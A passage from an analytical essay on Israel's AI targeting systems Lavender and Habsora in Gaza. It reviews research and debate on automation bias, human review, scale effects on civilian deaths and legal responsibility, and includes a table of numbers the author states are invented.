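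In a third kind of test, people judged whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which people approved strikes less readily if a decision-support system, rather than a human analyst, had supplied the intelligence. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and more detailed information removed it. The researchers found no automation bias. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, is also relevant to Elke Schwarz's claim that automation bias "cedes all authority, including moral authority" to the machine. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly, though people who deferred without noticing would not have mentioned it.

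The results may differ because the tasks were different. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second, and those who deferred tended to be the ones who had been unsure at first. The cadets could check a wing or a tail against a guide. If that explains the difference, people defer more when they lack the evidence or the time to check the advice, and an officer who had 20 seconds and no duty to open the file was in a worse position than the cadets.

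That is still only an inference, because these experiments did not test routinization, which is a claim about what happens after hundreds of decisions. The cadets made ten decisions each and Holbrook's participants made 12, with no quota to meet and no commander shouting for more. Some Israeli analysts also told interviewers that they distrusted AI scores, so it is not safe to assume that analysts trusted their tools.

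### The exchange with Heller

The most direct challenge to Renic and Elke Schwarz comes from Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Heller described how bias, stress and exhaustion distort soldiers' decisions, and concluded that on obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Renic and Schwarz replied in 2024, and Heller answered his critics in 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The exchange is mainly about weapons that attack on their own.

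Elke Schwarz and Renic object that Heller compares real humans with an idealised machine. His evidence for what machines can recognise includes one company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy and another's promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They also object to judging people and machines on the same scale. In their view, law and moral responsibility presuppose human agents, who are fallible but can understand what it means to kill and can answer for it.

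Heller agrees that company claims deserve suspicion. But his test allows an army to use an autonomous weapon only in situations where the army has shown that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he says this never required a perfect machine. In dense cities, an army may not meet that standard for decades, if ever. If his critics would reject a weapon that killed fewer civilians, he thinks they should explain why human understanding is worth the extra deaths. If they only doubt that such a weapon will exist, the disagreement is empirical.

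Heller discusses Lavender and Habsora near the end, in his answer to a third scholar, Marta Bo. He writes that Israel's reliance on them creates "significant cause for concern". He accepts that automation bias is real and powerful, but says it matters only when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. When they are accurate, he argues, the danger is undertrust, in which a person overrules good advice.

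His demand for evidence applies equally to decision-support systems. The useful comparison is between officers with the tool and officers without it, and nobody has published one for Gaza. Critics who say the tools made judgment worse therefore lack this evidence, as does the IDF, which says they reduce error.

The point about deference may hold for deciding whether a man is a militant, but it applies less well to approving a strike on his home. The officer must also decide whether killing him justifies the expected deaths of his family and neighbours, and a correct identification doesn't settle that. An officer could defer to a machine that correctly identified the man and still approve an unlawful attack. The IDF says officers assess civilian harm separately for each strike, so much depends on how seriously they took those assessments.

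Undertrusting Habsora also has different consequences from the undertrust on the Vincennes, where the crew ignored information that should have stopped them from firing. Habsora proposes targets, so an officer who wrongly ignores it will usually attack less. People may still die if a militant goes on to kill someone, but they will seldom be the civilians who live around him. Heller's argument that the law depends mostly on visible things, such as uniforms and raised hands, is also hard to apply to Lavender, which reportedly inferred membership from data about people whom the army then attacked at home.

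The argument from responsibility is weaker against these systems than against autonomous weapons, because a person approves every strike. Kozlovski notes that this person can in principle catch mistakes and answer for them, but thinks rubber-stamping and the opacity of machine learning make the role almost meaningless. These problems might excuse a junior officer who could not have known which names were wrong, but they are a much weaker excuse for a commander who knew the error rate and told officers to go ahead anyway.

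### Scale without error

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that scale could weaken restraint even if every reviewer judged well. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, and armies have always left many such targets alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. If software found fifty lawful targets a day, compared with the hundred a year that analysts could find, this practical limit would largely disappear, and an army could destroy far more without breaking any rule or trusting a machine too much.

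One remedy they discuss is a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. They acknowledge that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage armed groups to hide among civilians even more.

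Shereshevsky presents this as theory rather than as a finding about Gaza. It explains "target expansion" more simply than Kelman's three processes do, because it doesn't require any change in people's psychology. But an army with a longer list of targets doesn't have to attack all of them. Shereshevsky expects the danger to be greatest where hostility already gives an army reason to strike as many targets as it can. In those cases, the army's motive may matter as much as the software.

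## Was AI the cause of the destruction, or a justification for it?

The IDF said it was choosing targets with its most advanced intelligence tools in the same weeks that its aircraft destroyed whole neighbourhoods. An army that simply wants to flatten a city has little use for software that distinguishes between buildings. Ori Schwarz, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, calls this apparent contradiction the October paradox and tries to solve it in *Technologies of distinction for indiscriminate killing* (*Big Data & Society*, 2026).

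He argues that the army needed the tools to produce a separate reason for each strike. The more reasons it had, the more it could bomb without abandoning its own legal procedures. He applies this argument to the air campaign of 8 to 27 October 2023, before the main ground invasion. He doesn't claim that AI alone explains the killing, and he also cites the shock and hatred that followed the Hamas attack, an older indifference to Palestinian lives in Israeli politics, and settlers' hopes of recolonising Gaza.

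### A reason for every strike

The argument starts with a military doctrine that emerged early this century, when Israeli commanders began to treat enemy deaths as a goal rather than a means of taking ground, and to judge units by how many fighters they killed. The army officially adopted this "lethalness" doctrine in 2019, when Kochavi became chief of staff. In 2022 he called "the industrialization of precise extermination" a central principle.

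The air force had put lawyers into its kill chain, and a strike on an intelligence target needed a documented reason. One air force officer said that if a commander on the ground asked for an air strike on a house because it spoiled his view, the air force would refuse, but he could ask a nearby tank to fire three shells at it without being questioned.

Finding a reason to attack someone was easy when Israel was hunting a few senior commanders whose roles were well known. It became much harder in October 2023, when the army decided to attack tens of thousands of junior Hamas members and had to connect each of them to an armed group.

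AI supplied those connections in bulk. In earlier wars the army ran out of targets after a few days or weeks, and the bombing slowed. It set up a Targeting Directorate in 2019 to prevent this. The directorate's system, Habsora, looks for objects that resemble previously approved targets and ranks them so that analysts start with those most likely to be approved. Lavender, whose scores the army used to decide whom to kill in Gaza, grew out of a form of predictive policing. After a wave of attacks in autumn 2015, Israel's internal security service similarly scored Palestinian teenagers on their social media activity and other data, and arrested hundreds of them before they had done anything.

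Each building on the list could then have its own justification, perhaps an intercepted call for one and a militant's address for the next. Thousands of strikes, each justified separately, could together level a district. Ori Schwarz thinks that here the software turned ordinary buildings into targets, rather than finding the few targets among them, which is what people usually praise such software for.

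The destruction had causes beyond AI, because the army also loosened its rules. It allowed more civilian deaths per strike and stopped "roof-knocking", the small strikes it had used to warn residents to leave. It brought down whole towers because of a military target on one floor. According to Abraham's reporting, high-rises and other "power targets" made up half of the targets in the first five days of the war.

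One senior intelligence officer said that if the system found a missile under a housing complex, the target "gives me the moral cover" for an attack that would kill hundreds of residents. He also asked whether it still mattered if there had been targets under all the houses, now that the town of Beit Hanoun was "a pile of dust". This was his opinion, and other officers described the same procedures as a real restraint.

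### Analysts who distrusted the scores

Ori Schwarz interviewed Israeli reserve officers from intelligence and the air force who knew the targeting systems. He also used interviews that the historian Adam Raz had conducted separately, along with press reports and the army's public statements. He doesn't state how many officers the two men spoke to. The officers are anonymous, some refused to discuss certain subjects, and people who built or ran these tools have an interest in describing them as careful and lawful. The interviews are still valuable because several contradict what other critics have assumed.

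Many analysts did not defer to the targeting systems. A developer complained that analysts wanted to be "not 100% but 200%" certain. Another interviewee said the army had built and then abandoned an "enormous" number of systems because users didn't believe the scores. Analysts wanted an account of why a place was a target that a colleague could challenge. One officer pointed out that a location many militants visit might be a weapons store, but it might also be a very good restaurant. Lawyers sat in on decisions and asked how the analysts would explain them in The Hague.

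Developers got round this distrust by playing down the AI. They showed analysts that a respected former intelligence officer, whom the article calls Sharon, had already reviewed the target. Analysts trusted targets with her name on them but started again from scratch when they heard that it was "just the model". This is good evidence against automation bias in the usual sense, but an analyst who accepts a target because Sharon has reviewed it isn't examining it either.

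Some senior officers wanted to send the highest-scoring targets directly to the aircraft, arguing that an error rate below 1 percent was legitimate. The army rejected the idea. Officers said that nobody wanted to be the first to let a machine decide to attack, that the law requires a responsible person, and that the army did not want "mistakes without owners". One said that even 99.1 percent accuracy would not be good enough.

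That standard is hard to reconcile with Abraham's report that the army adopted Lavender's lists at about 90 percent accuracy. The officers may have been describing different systems, since much of the interview material concerns Habsora. Or the army may have refused full automation in principle while its reviewers came close to it in practice. Ori Schwarz reports both accounts without settling which is right.

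The most awkward finding for critics of the technology is an interviewee's account of what he called a live experiment, in which he compared an AI system with a group of intelligence officers. He said the AI was right more often, and concluded that he would "bomb more innocent people" if he followed the officers. Both sides of the debate lack this kind of comparison, but this is one person's recollection, without figures or any account of how he established the right answers.

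### Fewer errors and more deaths

Ori Schwarz supposes, for the sake of argument, that the officer was right. Much criticism of military AI concerns errors and bias. Human Rights Watch (2024), for example, assessed four of the army's digital tools and objected to their faulty data and inexact approximations. Schwarz thinks this criticism is sound but incomplete. Like Shereshevsky and Shany, he is concerned with scale, and he argues that a flawless system could have led to the same result, because strikes on correctly identified militants still kill the people around them.

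The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that every strike kills four civilian bystanders, and that a strike on a wrongly identified person kills that civilian as well. Suppose also that analysts working by hand are wrong 20 percent of the time, and that AI reduces this to 10 percent.

| Invented scenario | Strikes | Wrong targets | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts by hand | 100 | 20 | 420 |
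| AI with half the error rate | 1,000 | 100 | 4,100 |
| AI with no errors | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Analysts by hand, but the army strikes just as often | 1,000 | 200 | 4,200 |

With AI, the average number of civilians killed per strike falls from 4.2 to 4.1, but the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000, so total civilian deaths rise from 420 to 4,100. The total passes 420 at the 103rd strike, and the other 897 strikes add to it. Removing every remaining error would prevent only 100 of the 4,100 deaths, because nearly all the dead are bystanders. Even if no bystanders died, deaths would rise from 20 to 100, because ten times as many strikes at half the error rate means five times as many mistakes.

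The IDF said in a statement to the Washington Post, also carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. That could be true of each strike even if total collateral damage rose.

In the last row of the table, AI saved 100 lives if the army would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway. The tools are to blame for the extra deaths only if they increased the number of strikes, and we can't determine that from an error rate.

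### Alibis and thresholds

Anthony Downey, of Birmingham City University, also thinks the technology serves to excuse killing. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) argues that the human in the loop is a "convenient fallacy" that lets an army deny it has automated killing. Downey adds that deferring to a supposedly objective machine lets people pass off a wrongful death as a mechanical error. Ori Schwarz, by contrast, thinks the justification comes before the strike and is meant for people inside the army, such as the pilot who has to drop the bomb.

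Downey's two excuses are hard to use together, because an army that points to the person who approved a strike can't easily blame the machine. The IDF has consistently pointed to the person. There is some evidence, though, that the machine made killing easier for those involved. One of Abraham's sources, whom he calls B., had lost people on 7 October and said of Lavender, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." B. also trusted Lavender more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and supporters of such systems make the same comparison.

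Downey is more persuasive on thresholds, the cut-off scores through which he suspects political aims enter the system. He first cites an Israeli colonel's remark that his staff updated their systems 150 times in ten days of fighting in 2021, as unusual cases kept arising. Downey presumes that the updates added doubtful cases to the target list, but they could equally have removed false matches. B.'s testimony is better evidence because it shows that someone chose to lower the standard for targeting. On days when targets ran short, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to return police officers and civil defence workers.

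Noah Sylvia concludes that the tools could have been used to limit harm to civilians. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) argues that a reliable system with a high threshold would reduce the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while the same system with a low threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign. Sylvia's earlier RUSI commentary, on the army's hurried reviews, described other ways to limit harm. Planners could use software to compare the likely civilian deaths from different bombs and locations, and cancel a strike if no option was acceptable. They could also feed the results of past strikes back into the system. Sylvia saw no sign that the IDF was trying to learn in this way, and blamed failures of accuracy "solely on human choices".

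Ori Schwarz lists Sylvia among the critics who concentrate on error, which is only partly fair. A high threshold addresses only misidentification, and in the invented example even perfect identification leaves 4,000 civilians dead. But Sylvia's proposals about planning would do more. If better planning reduced bystander deaths from four per strike to one, the AI scenario with a 10 percent error rate would kill 1,100 civilians instead of 4,100. That is still more than the 420 killed in the 100 strikes planned by hand, so limiting harm would also require the army to attack fewer of the targets it found.

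In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) worries that talk of fallible technology has become an excuse. If people treat faulty software as both the problem and the thing to fix, they may come to accept wrongful deaths as a normal consequence of using it.

### "Genocide by algorithm"

*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) makes the most sweeping charge. Branislav Radeljić uses "genocide by algorithm" to mean high-tech killing in which a state delegates decisions to opaque systems and can then deny that it intended the result. He assigns political responsibility to governments, professional responsibility to the engineers, companies and officers who build and run the systems, and personal responsibility to individuals who took part when they could have resisted. His account usefully corrects the idea that nobody is responsible when a machine is involved.

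The phrase itself is harder to defend. Genocide in law requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Radeljić calls his concept a "conceptual provocation" and suggests that genocidal violence might emerge from engineered systems rather than only from someone's intention. But if nobody intended to destroy a group, the killing doesn't meet the legal definition, however terrible it was. If Israel's leaders did intend it, their intent makes the killing genocide, and the algorithm is one of the means.

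Others who accuse Israel of genocide, including Amnesty International, rely on much evidence besides the use of software, such as officials' statements and the deprivation of food and water. Israel rejects the accusation. Lewi Stone and a co-author also reject it, arguing in the *Journal of Contemporary Antisemitism* (2024) that critics had misrepresented attacks on Hamas combatants as genocide.

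Radeljić admits that secrecy makes it difficult to trace direct responsibility from an algorithm's decision to a civilian's death. He also lists Iron Dome and Pegasus among the tools that reportedly automate target selection in Gaza, but Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets and Pegasus is spyware for phones.

### Bombing without AI

Air forces have often destroyed cities without AI targeting tools. Allied bombers burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo in the Second World War, and Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny in the winter of 1999–2000. Ori Schwarz can answer that those forces did not need a documented reason for attacking each building. He claims that an air force that wanted to follow its legal procedures, or at least to believe it was following them, needed AI to cause destruction on this scale.

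The 2014 war gives this argument some support. The Israeli army was also fighting Hamas in Gaza then, and its bombing declined when it ran out of targets. The army was short of targets in October 2023 too, when Halevi told ministers that he did not have 5,000 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care." But his reply is equally good evidence that the pressure to bomb came from the government, not the software.

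The army's production figures fit the theory less well. On the 27th day of the war, the IDF announced that it had attacked 12,000 targets and that its round-the-clock "target factory" had produced 1,200 new ones. Ori Schwarz treats this as the peak of AI-driven acceleration. But 1,200 in 27 days is about 44 a day, less than half the rate Kochavi claimed for 2021, and only a tenth of the number attacked. Even if the target bank held nearly 5,000 when the war began, that leaves about half of the 12,000 unexplained. The 1,200 may cover only part of the army's output. Many strikes may also have hit targets that never entered the bank, since Sylvia notes that the IDF apparently turned to targets of opportunity as the bank emptied.

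Israeli commanders also did not always think they needed a separate reason to destroy each house. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, in which Israel heavily bombed the Dahiya quarter of Beirut, General Gadi Eisenkot promised to treat any village from which Israel came under fire the same way, with "disproportionate force." Downey recounts that Eisenkot said Israel regarded these villages as military bases, not civilian villages. He used this claim, without any data, to justify destroying whole villages.

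*Algorithms of War* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, quotes an intelligence source who made a similar point to Abraham about the present war. The source said that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, it is because someone in the army decided that her death was acceptable in order to hit another target. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," the source said. If that is right, officers did not hold back even when they had better information.

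The answer therefore depends largely on whether pilots would have bombed without designated targets. Ori Schwarz describes a long-standing ethos in the air force of following legal procedure, and argues that designated targets spared pilots a moral dilemma. But he concedes that nobody knows whether pilots would otherwise have refused to bomb, and he cites none who did refuse. In his account of the later war, he also describes bulldozers systematically demolishing neighbourhoods in the summer of 2025, which did not depend on pilots.
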